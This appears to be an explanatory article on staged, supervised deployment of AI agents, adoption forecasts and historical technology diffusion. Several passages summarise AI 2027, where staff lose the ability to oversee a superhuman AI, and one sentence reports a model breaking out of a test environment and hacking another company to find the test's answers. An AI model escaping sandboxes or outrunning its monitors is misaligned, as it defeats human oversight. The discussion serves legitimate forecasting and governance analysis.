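# Gradual deployment of advanced AI under human supervision, and what earlier technology forecasts say about it

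## What does gradual deployment under human supervision mean?

Gradual deployment under human supervision means bringing an AI system into use in steps. At each step, people approve, watch or check the system's work, and they let it do more as its record improves. Many forecasters expect advanced AI to enter the economy this way, as do people who already work with it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of practitioners in fields such as energy and defence, found near-universal agreement that humans make each decision by default today. Most interviewees also expected people to shift from deciding to overseeing over time. One interviewee from the energy industry described building confidence in a system until a firm could "incrementally release the human".

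That expectation contains two predictions that have to be discussed in different terms. One is about how quickly AI will spread, and the other is about whether people will keep supervising it once it has.

### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path of a technology into four parts. Invention is developing a new method. Innovation is making a product people can use. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use it, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises.

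AI for programming has gone through all four stages. Researchers invented large language models, which turned out to be able to write computer code. The innovation came when companies built code editors around those models. Adoption happens when a programmer switches to such an editor or a bank buys it for its developers. Diffusion happens as millions of these decisions add up, people who never learned to program start making simple apps, and firms rearrange their work around the change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk based on the essay, Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage: benchmark tests for the model, "uplift" studies (which test how much a product helps its users) for the editor, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the later adaptation. A high benchmark score therefore provides evidence about the invention but very little about the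 later stages.

The parts overlap in practice. Early users find faults that didn't appear in laboratory tests, developers fix them, and the better product attracts more users, so innovation and diffusion reinforce each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor classify AI as a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Such a technology reaches different fields at different times, so AI code editors can be in wide use while AI in claims handling or surgery has barely begun.

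### Staged deployment and three forms of supervision

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, each of which widens who may use it or what it may do, with the option of going back a step. A developer or firm chooses it for one system, whereas diffusion is the combined result of what everybody does. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends staged deployment for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The framework suggests widening a rollout in any of three ways: from trained users to everyone else, from vetted tools to open ones, or from low-risk internal systems to the rest.

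Companies do not always deploy AI gradually. They often release a new chatbot feature to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. They can still gradually expand which actions the AI is allowed to take, and the form of supervision matters when they do.

Under prior approval, a person must agree to each action before the system takes it. Under monitoring with intervention, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Under review by sample, a person checks only some of the finished work. Engineers and lawyers often speak instead of a human "in", "on" or "over" the loop, but they use these phrases loosely, so *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes replacing the spatial image with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no output, it is under prior approval. If it carries on, the person can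 at most stop it.

The test distinguishes cases that look alike. A system might make a payment only if a clerk clicks yes, or make it after ten minutes unless the clerk clicks no. The clerk and the screen may be the same, but while the clerk is at lunch, no payments go out under the first rule and all of them do under the second. A routine signature still counts as a gate if the payment cannot go out without it. A weekly batch check counts as control over individual decisions if those decisions wait for the check, however long that takes. If the decisions have already taken effect, the reviewer can only change how the system handles later cases or try to repair the damage.

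### An insurance claims agent, step by step

Suppose an insurer acquires an AI agent to handle household claims: burst pipes, stolen bicycles, storm damage.

At first the AI only drafts a decision and a letter from the claim, the policy and the photographs, and a clerk uses the draft or discards it. The insurer needs some evidence before even this step, and the obvious source is last year's closed claims, because it already knows what its staff decided. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. The agent first replays archived cases. Later it runs in "shadow mode", where its answers have no effect and the organisation measures how often they match those of human analysts. The organisation that will rely on the agent sets the pass mark.

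The next step is acting with approval, where the agent fills in the payment order and the clerk releases it. Good drafts alone do not justify this step, because an agent that writes excellent letters may still send money to the wrong account. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states that evidence of analytical competence is not evidence for autonomous execution. The insurer would therefore want to see the agent use a test copy of the payment system first, though success there would not guarantee success in the live system.

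The insurer needs a record of how the approvals went before it lets the AI act without approval while people watch. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar system that repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud network. Its operators track the share of incidents resolved correctly, the time taken, the share of unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the system had to undo its own work, and how often engineers overrode it. All of these must meet set thresholds for a minimum period before the agent gets more authority.

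The length of record needed depends on how low an error rate it has to show. If one payment in a hundred were wrong, a run of 300 payments would still all be correct about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). So 300 correct payments in a row give reasonable confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 in a row. Rare and expensive errors need far longer records than common ones, which is one reason to start with small claims.

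However, a clerk who almost never overrides the agent may be supervising a very good one, or may have stopped reading its recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to tell these apart, including making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. Without such checks, the insurer might give the agent more responsibility because of approvals that clerks gave without reading.

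When the agent acts under monitoring, it pays claims below, say, £500 after a short delay, during which a clerk watching the queue can stop any payment. Larger claims still wait for approval. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint, though the looser arrangements it describes require approval only for payments above a preset amount. At this stage, the insurer needs evidence about the alarms as much as about the agent. The clerk cannot read every claim, so the insurer has to show that the system flags bad payments, not just unusual ones, and that the clerk stops them in time.

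Finally, the insurer reviews by sample. Nobody monitors claims as they are processed, and an auditor checks 2% of the closed claims each month. This is cheap, but it can miss faults. Suppose the insurer settles 10,000 claims a month and a new fault causes wrong decisions on 50 of them. The auditor reads 200 files, which include one of the 50 on average. In a little over a third of months the sample includes none of them, so the report shows no problem even though 50 households received a wrong decision. A larger sample, or one weighted towards unusual claims, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

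Each of these steps can be reversed. In Malik's system, too many failures in one category of incident within a set time return that category to a lower level of trust, while a rise in failures across all categories can return the whole system to giving advice. For the insurer, a run of bad decisions on water damage would return those claims to human approval without affecting bicycle claims. A storm that brings in claims unlike any in the record should also return claims to human approval, and so should a new version of the underlying model, because the evidence was about the old one. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, gives a model upgrade as its example of what should trigger an automatic demotion.

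The proposals mostly agree that reducing an agent's authority should be easier than expanding it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority over one skill at a time, and only with both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but it loses that authority automatically when quality falls. This makes sense when mistakes do more harm than delay. The insurer would lose some hours of clerks' time to a needless demotion, but a mistaken promotion would lead to wrong payments until somebody noticed. A cooling-off period after each change keeps the agent from switching back and forth between levels.

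Real systems differ in how far they have moved up these steps. Malik reports that the network agent resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human involvement, and takes unneeded action in fewer than 5% of cases. But its designers required every action to be reversible. An insurer can restore a database more easily than it can undo the harm to a family that spent a month in a flooded house because of a wrongful refusal. In disaster imaging, *Trust Before Autonomy* found that no agent had formally passed even the first of its gates, partly because existing benchmarks do not measure what the gate requires.

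### The S-curve

The claims agent shows one firm extending permission. To describe thousands of firms doing so, forecasters usually draw an S-curve, in which adoption is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near its ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the proportion of possible users who have adopted by time t, in years. K is the ceiling, the proportion who will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and exp is the exponential function.

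The time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on r. Adoption reaches a fraction p of the ceiling at t = t0 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / r. The logarithm is about −2.2 for p = 0.1 and about +2.2 for p = 0.9, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r years. That is 11 years when r = 0.4 and 5.5 years when r = 0.8.

The formula is less helpful early on, when forecasters most want it, because they can estimate the growth rate from early data but not the ceiling. While adoption is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential (growing by about 49% a year if r = 0.4), and a low ceiling with an early midpoint looks the same as a high ceiling with a late one. At r = 0.4, for example, a product that will stop at 20% of firms and one that will reach 80%, with its midpoint three and a half years later, follow nearly identical paths until adoption reaches 1% or 2%.

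Adoption can also look much further along when measured by the share of people who have used a technology than by the share of working hours they spend using it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Because most of them used it infrequently, it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

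### Three kinds of forecast

People who argue about the future of AI are often forecasting different things. A capability forecast is about what AI will be able to do, such as decide household insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk by some date. A forecast of use is about how widely people will rely on it, such as whether half of insurers will let an agent settle claims. A forecast of effects is about what follows, such as insurers employing a third fewer clerks, or premiums falling. Each forecast can come true while the next one fails. The agent may be good enough and insurers may still not buy it, or they may all buy it and keep their clerks busy with claims nobody had time to investigate before.

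The same forecaster can predict a technology well and its social effects badly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their own earlier essay, his predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about a great deal and have an interest in that verdict, but they say he conceded the point about social effects.

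None of these forecasts establishes how closely people will supervise the systems they use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. They describe five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The least autonomous version suggests search terms while the user does the work, and the most autonomous writes the whole report alone while the user can only switch it off. The law can also determine the level of supervision. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the system can do.

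Adoption can be fast while supervision stays close. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because they helped programmers instead of working alone. Supervision can also be loose where adoption is narrow, as when one company lets an agent repair the company's network.

Deployment and supervision can vary independently, but they do affect each other. If approving a claim takes three minutes, 10,000 claims a month take 500 hours, or about three full-time clerks, and 100,000 claims take about thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in most settings, requiring human approval for everything gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the approver stops checking carefully or a less careful competitor wins the business. They expect monitoring and auditing to replace case-by-case approval,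 with people still in control.

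## What speeds and routes do forecasters predict?

Well-known forecasts range from AI transforming the economy over several decades to a company building superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) less than three years after the forecast was published. Forecasters also disagree about where the change will start. Some expect thousands of ordinary firms to adopt AI one at a time, while others expect an AI company to automate its own research first, with the rest of the economy possibly catching up later.

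### Decades of change, with people directing AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy on a timescale of decades. They expect methods to improve faster than products, and products to improve faster than firms can reorganise around them. They expect AI to spread from one sector to another, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They give no year by which a particular share of work will have changed.

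Narayanan and Kapoor's more distinctive prediction is that a growing share of people's work will be directing AI, which means specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. They expect mental work to change as factory work did with mechanisation, when machines took over much of the manual labour and people moved into running the machines. At the insurer in the previous section, the clerk who used to decide claims would write the agent's rules, look into its alarms and audit closed files. Supervision would then be a growing source of employment long after AI stopped being new.

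A forecast of "decades" is hard to refute early, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Automation that starts inside one laboratory

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is slightly ahead of its rivals. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. The story begins with gradual deployment. In mid-2025, companies sell AI agents as personal assistants that need the user's prior approval to make a purchase, and not many people use them. Coding agents already have more freedom. They take instructions through a chat program and make substantial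 changes to software on their own.

In *AI 2027*, the most important deployment in 2027 happens inside the AI company OpenBrain. The company has an automated coder by January but does not sell it. In March it builds Agent-3, which codes better than the best human engineer, and runs 200,000 copies of it on AI research. By May it has still released neither system. Britain's AI safety institute does not know about them, because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and counts only deployment to outsiders. The public first gets a version of Agent-3 in July, when OpenBrain, under competitive pressure, releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker but costs a tenth as much. The release of an earlier model, Agent-1-mini, had already thrown the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil in late 2026. By July 2027 firms have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants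 who can fit AI into a business do very well.

In the version where the race continues, *AI 2027* gives August 2027 for an AI that can do all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best human, November for one that is vastly better, and December for superintelligence. Businesses have about five months between the first release of an AI better than OpenBrain's typical employee and the arrival of superintelligence, which is barely enough time for the claims agent in the previous section to get through its first trials.

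These dates depend on a calculation of how much AI speeds up AI research. Take the step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that it would take about 3.5 years if only humans worked on the software. They assume that AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the beginning of the step and by 25 at the end, rising exponentially in between. If x is the fraction of the step already completed, the multiplier is 5 × 5^x, and the step takes

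3.5 × ∫₀¹ dx / (5 × 5^x) = 3.5 × 0.8 / (5 × ln 5) ≈ 0.35 years

or about four months, so the average speed-up is roughly tenfold. If both multipliers were half as large, the step would take eight months. The authors attach high uncertainty to all of these numbers.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff lose the ability to supervise their AI while they are still formally in charge. By April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, so OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help monitor it. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging. Removing all the humans would still halve the speed of research, because the best of them have judgement that the AI lacks. By September, the staff can barely follow the work. Like a company's board of directors, they can stop a project, but most of what they know about it comes from those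 they oversee. This is what the previous section called monitoring with intervention, but the staff can no longer tell when to intervene.

*AI 2027* describes events happening faster than its authors expected. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but their medians (the dates by which each thought it as likely as not) ranged from 2028 to 2030. The medians were later because the distribution had a long tail of later dates. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, about sixteen months after the nearest milestone in the story. Some of that gap was there from the beginning, because the story was already ahead of his median when it was published.

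### A planned slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Its authors stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

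Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the scenario's first two years, 2027 and 2028, AI companies still haven't automated coding. Software engineers spend much of their time managing agents that can't manage themselves. He thought this part could happen as written, but that the real pace would probably be somewhat faster. In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president negotiates a deal with China to ban runaway automated research.

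Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to both scenarios, describes the deal as a rising limit on AI capability. The two countries track down nearly all advanced chips, put them in data centres that each side can inspect, and raise the limit together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the top human experts while researchers, including very large numbers of those AIs, work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

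This route reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo complained in the interview that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and said it would be much better for the world if they automated those last. Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, so that competitors in other countries can catch up. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. The public would then use AI about as capable as anything inside a laboratory, and would have years to get used to each level of capability.

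However, the slowdown limits how capable AI becomes much more than how widely people use it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a cap that lets robot and chip production grow "only" fourfold a year, and an American limit of 80 million robots in 2032. Factories run by AI must stay inside special economic zones, where foreign inspectors can monitor them. Even so, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. The reviewer, who mostly agrees with the plan, thinks 30% to 60% a year is more likely. By 2036 or 2037, according to the interview, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a dividend from the sale of permits for chips and robots.

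Kokotajlo also said that if AI stopped improving today, existing models would still transform society over the next twenty years, on about the scale of the internet. That is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. The two sides agree more about how today's AI would spread than about whether AI as good as the best experts is coming soon and whether it would spread at the same pace.

In Plan A, people supervise mainly by handling exceptions. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system's actions and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. Humans and AIs also keep attacking the data centres' security to find weaknesses. The deal is reversible, as staged deployment should be, because if it collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity the other has built since signing. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs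 the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy.

Plan A puts the chance of its scenario, or something like it, happening at 5% to 20%. In the interview, Kokotajlo said he thought people would not solve these problems in time. Plan A is therefore poor evidence that deployment will be gradual. It shows that a group known for predicting very fast progress can describe a gradual path in detail, and that the group thinks this path would require an agreement between governments.

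### A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

Scenarios like these reflect the views of a few people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts from a much larger group: 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners surveyed them between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 were from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers paid participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

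Respondents first divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
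- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

Economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters leaned slightly more towards slow progress, giving it 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%. The public's averages for the three scenarios were 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Individual forecasts varied widely, and the middle half of the AI experts' probabilities for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

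Respondents then made two forecasts of American economic growth: an unconditional one, which took everything into account, and a conditional one, which assumed that the rapid scenario had come true. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth for the five years leading up to each date. Annual growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid progress |
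|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Under rapid progress, economists also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI. The typical economist's 80% range for 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61% for participation and from 1% to 7% for growth.

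The unconditional and conditional forecasts differ mainly because economists think rapid progress is unlikely. An unconditional forecast has to cover every scenario in proportion to its probability. Suppose, as a simplification, that the economists' 2.5% for 2050 were a weighted average. With a 14% chance of 3.5% growth, growth in the other scenarios would have to average about 2.3%, since 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.34 ≈ 2.5. The possibility of rapid progress then adds less than 0.2 percentage points. (Medians do not combine exactly like this, but the effect is similar.)

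Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth at a rate that the United States last sustained over a decade in the 1990s. In Plan A, growth exceeds 80% a year with AI that is only as good as the best experts. Low odds of highly capable AI by 2030 don't explain this gap, because the economists' figure already assumes such AI exists. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement in their sample about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from beliefs about how soon such AI would exist.

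The survey does not directly measure how fast respondents expect AI to spread. The researchers told them that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. An economist who forecast 3.5% growth might have expected slow adoption of very useful AI, or quick adoption of AI that adds little to output. The three scenarios also did not specify how closely people would supervise the systems. The words "assistant" and "collaborator" suggest that people remain involved, but a robotaxi that can drive anywhere could operate with or without a remote operator watching it.

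Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, and 121 of those met the researchers' criteria. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region to make them more like the people invited. This changed the results little, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded. The survey closed before most of the AI progress of 2026. Its respondents had not seen, for example, an OpenAI model break out of a test environment and hack another company to look for the test's answers, an incident that Kokotajlo discussed in July. They might now think rapid progress is more likely. But if economists doubled the 14% chance they gave it and changed nothing else, the simple average above would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.7%.

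### Scenarios that separate use from autonomy

Newer forecasts treat adoption and supervision separately. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a model of the American economy in which the user sets how many tasks AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes people, and how long workers take to find new jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates the model with three scenarios for 2030. Like the survey's rapid-progress figures, these are conditional forecasts. They show what would follow from certain assumptions without estimating how likely those assumptions are.

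In the modest scenario, AI has about the same economic effect as the internet, and output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, most of that half without help, but people still do most knowledge tasks without using AI. Even with this deployment gap, growth is twice the normal rate and output is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge tasks autonomously, firms adopt it quickly, and output is 32.4% higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek et al., 2026), the technical report behind the model, places the extreme scenario alongside accounts such as *AI 2027*.

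The scenarios differ in how much supervisory work they leave for people. Anthropic's example of the new work that AI might create is a nurse who checks how well an AI sorts incoming patients by urgency, or who reviews a care plan it has proposed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of work to grow. In the extreme scenario, AI creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people, which leaves little room for supervision to grow as a profession. The model does not distinguish between an AI that works alone under close monitoring and one that nobody checks.

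Anthropic also asked 10,980 Americans the model's questions in August 2026. The typical answers implied output 10% higher in 2030 than without AI, or about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over four years. About a tenth of respondents held views that matched the extreme scenario. The public in the earlier survey, who forecast growth directly, expected it to stay at 2.4% in total. Some of the difference may reflect what people learned about AI between the two surveys, but the questions also differed. Anthropic used its model to calculate growth from people's answers about AI, and people who say that AI will do a great deal of work do not necessarily expect the economy to grow much faster. Anthropic sells AI and built the model itself, though it took comments from outside economists, some of whom thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

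### The predictions side by side

The last column of the table lists observations that would weaken each prediction. A conditional forecast can be proved wrong only if its condition is met, so the survey's rapid-progress figures and Anthropic's scenarios may never be tested.

| Prediction | Speed | Route | What people supervise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades | Sector by sector, slowest where errors are dangerous | A growing share of jobs consists of directing and checking AI | Most sectors hand important decisions to AI within a few years, or AI use grows while supervisory work shrinks |
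| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence by December 2027 in the story; Kokotajlo's July 2026 median for automated AI research is the end of 2028 | AI research inside one company first, the wider economy months later | Staff keep formal control but can no longer follow the work | Automating AI research barely speeds up progress, or companies keep releasing their best models promptly |
| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, 2026 (a recommendation) | Expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, superintelligence in 2040, very fast economic growth in between | Broad access across companies and countries, under a US–China deal | AIs watch other AIs and refer suspicious cases to people, until a handover around 2040 | Automated research runs ahead before any deal, or expert-level AI spreads widely and growth stays ordinary |
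| Survey by Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | Growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030; economists expect 3.3% if AI progress is rapid | Not specified; the scenarios describe capability only | Not asked | Growth far from 2.5% by 2030, or rapid progress with growth outside the economists' range of 1.2% to 5.5% |
| Substantial scenario from Anthropic, 2026 (conditional) | Output 8.3% higher by 2030 than without AI | Through knowledge work, with use well behind capability | People do most knowledge tasks without AI; AI does most of its share alone | AI reaches the assumed levels of use and autonomy, and growth does not rise |

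## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

Most of the technologies that economic historians have measured took decades to spread, though the time varied greatly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. This average seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change, but it combines very different cases and doesn't explain why adoption took so long.

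### Adoption lags across countries

The 15 technologies come from transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. A country's adoption lag is the time between a version of a technology becoming available in the world and the country starting to use it. Comin and Hobijn infer this lag from how use grew afterwards, measured for example by the number of trucks in a country. In their model, each new version of a technology adds to output, but it adds less the more versions a country already has. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly. How much growth has slowed by a given year indicates how long ago the country started using the technology.

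Times varied widely around the average. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average at 47 years and the standard deviation at 39, so the range within one standard deviation of the average is 8 to 86 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. A forecaster who knows only that a new technology is important therefore learns little from the average.

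Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones. Comin and Hobijn found this acceleration throughout the two centuries, so it began long before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends their method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years, with lags declining over time. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries with little of a technology caught up with those that had more three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

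However, a short lag means only that a technology arrived early. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries the lags of rich and poor countries have converged, while how much they use technologies after arrival has diverged. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also report that technologies do not follow a logistic S-curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them.

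### The electric motor in the factory

The best-known explanation of a long delay comes from the economist Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why productivity had barely responded by the 1980s, even though businesses had been buying computers for years. He compared computers with electricity, which dynamos generate. Edison had a working light bulb in 1879 and a power station in 1881. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

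*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up about 25% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. If the ceiling is 100%, these figures closely fit an S-curve with a growth rate (r) of about 0.12 per year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take about 37 years.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

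The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the friction in the shafts and the position of the looms stayed the same.

During the 1890s some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines, so they could switch off a department that had no work. Devine reports that this typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was 0.1% to 0.75% of total cost, too little to persuade most owners to rebuild a factory.

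The large gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Overhead cranes could use the space where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. A motor failure stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably cover the better cases, but even a much smaller gain would have exceeded the saving on coal.

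Many engineers understood this by 1904, but individual motors did not become the usual form of electric drive until after the First World War. Giving each machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing one, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had designed their lathes for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest had adapted only 30% of their range. Cheap electricity from utilities was also slow to arrive, and in 1909 factories still generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity.

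David attributed the slow pace mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage that Pethokoukis quotes. A steam-age factory with years of life left was worth keeping, even if nobody would have built another like it. The new layout made most sense in a new factory, and manufacturers built many of those in the 1920s. Some factories never converted, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn a line shaft in 1962.

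The published shares therefore give a misleading date for the change that mattered. Most of the 25% in 1909 came from motors that turned shafts. By 1929 the bias was in the opposite direction, because a factory that gave each machine its own motor installed several times as much capacity for the same work.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity gains came about as late as the new factories did. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

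In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation for such delays, which they called the productivity J-curve. A technology like electricity requires heavy investment that statisticians do not count, such as retraining staff and developing new procedures. Measured productivity can fall while firms make this investment and rise steeply once it produces results.

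In an invented example, an insurer has 100 employees, each producing £100,000 of services a year. It buys a new computer system, and for two years ten employees do nothing but redesign procedures and train their colleagues. In the second year the other 90 are 5% more productive. In the third year all 100 are back to their usual work and 15% more productive than at the start. The last column of the table includes the redesign and training as output, valued at £100,000 for each employee who does it.

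| Year | Employees on redesign and training | Services produced | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting redesign and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | £10.00m | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | £9.00m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | £9.45m | £94,500 | £104,500 |
| 3 | 0 | £11.50m | £115,000 | £115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, even though everyone is working as hard as before, because it leaves out the useful work that a tenth of them are doing. In the third year it rises by 22%, while the fuller measure rises by only 10%, so the statistics understate the improvement at first and overstate it later.

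The insurer would have spent the same £1 million of staff time and reported the same 10% fall in the first year even if its new procedures were useless. Low productivity after a wave of investment is therefore compatible with a coming boom, but it isn't evidence of one.

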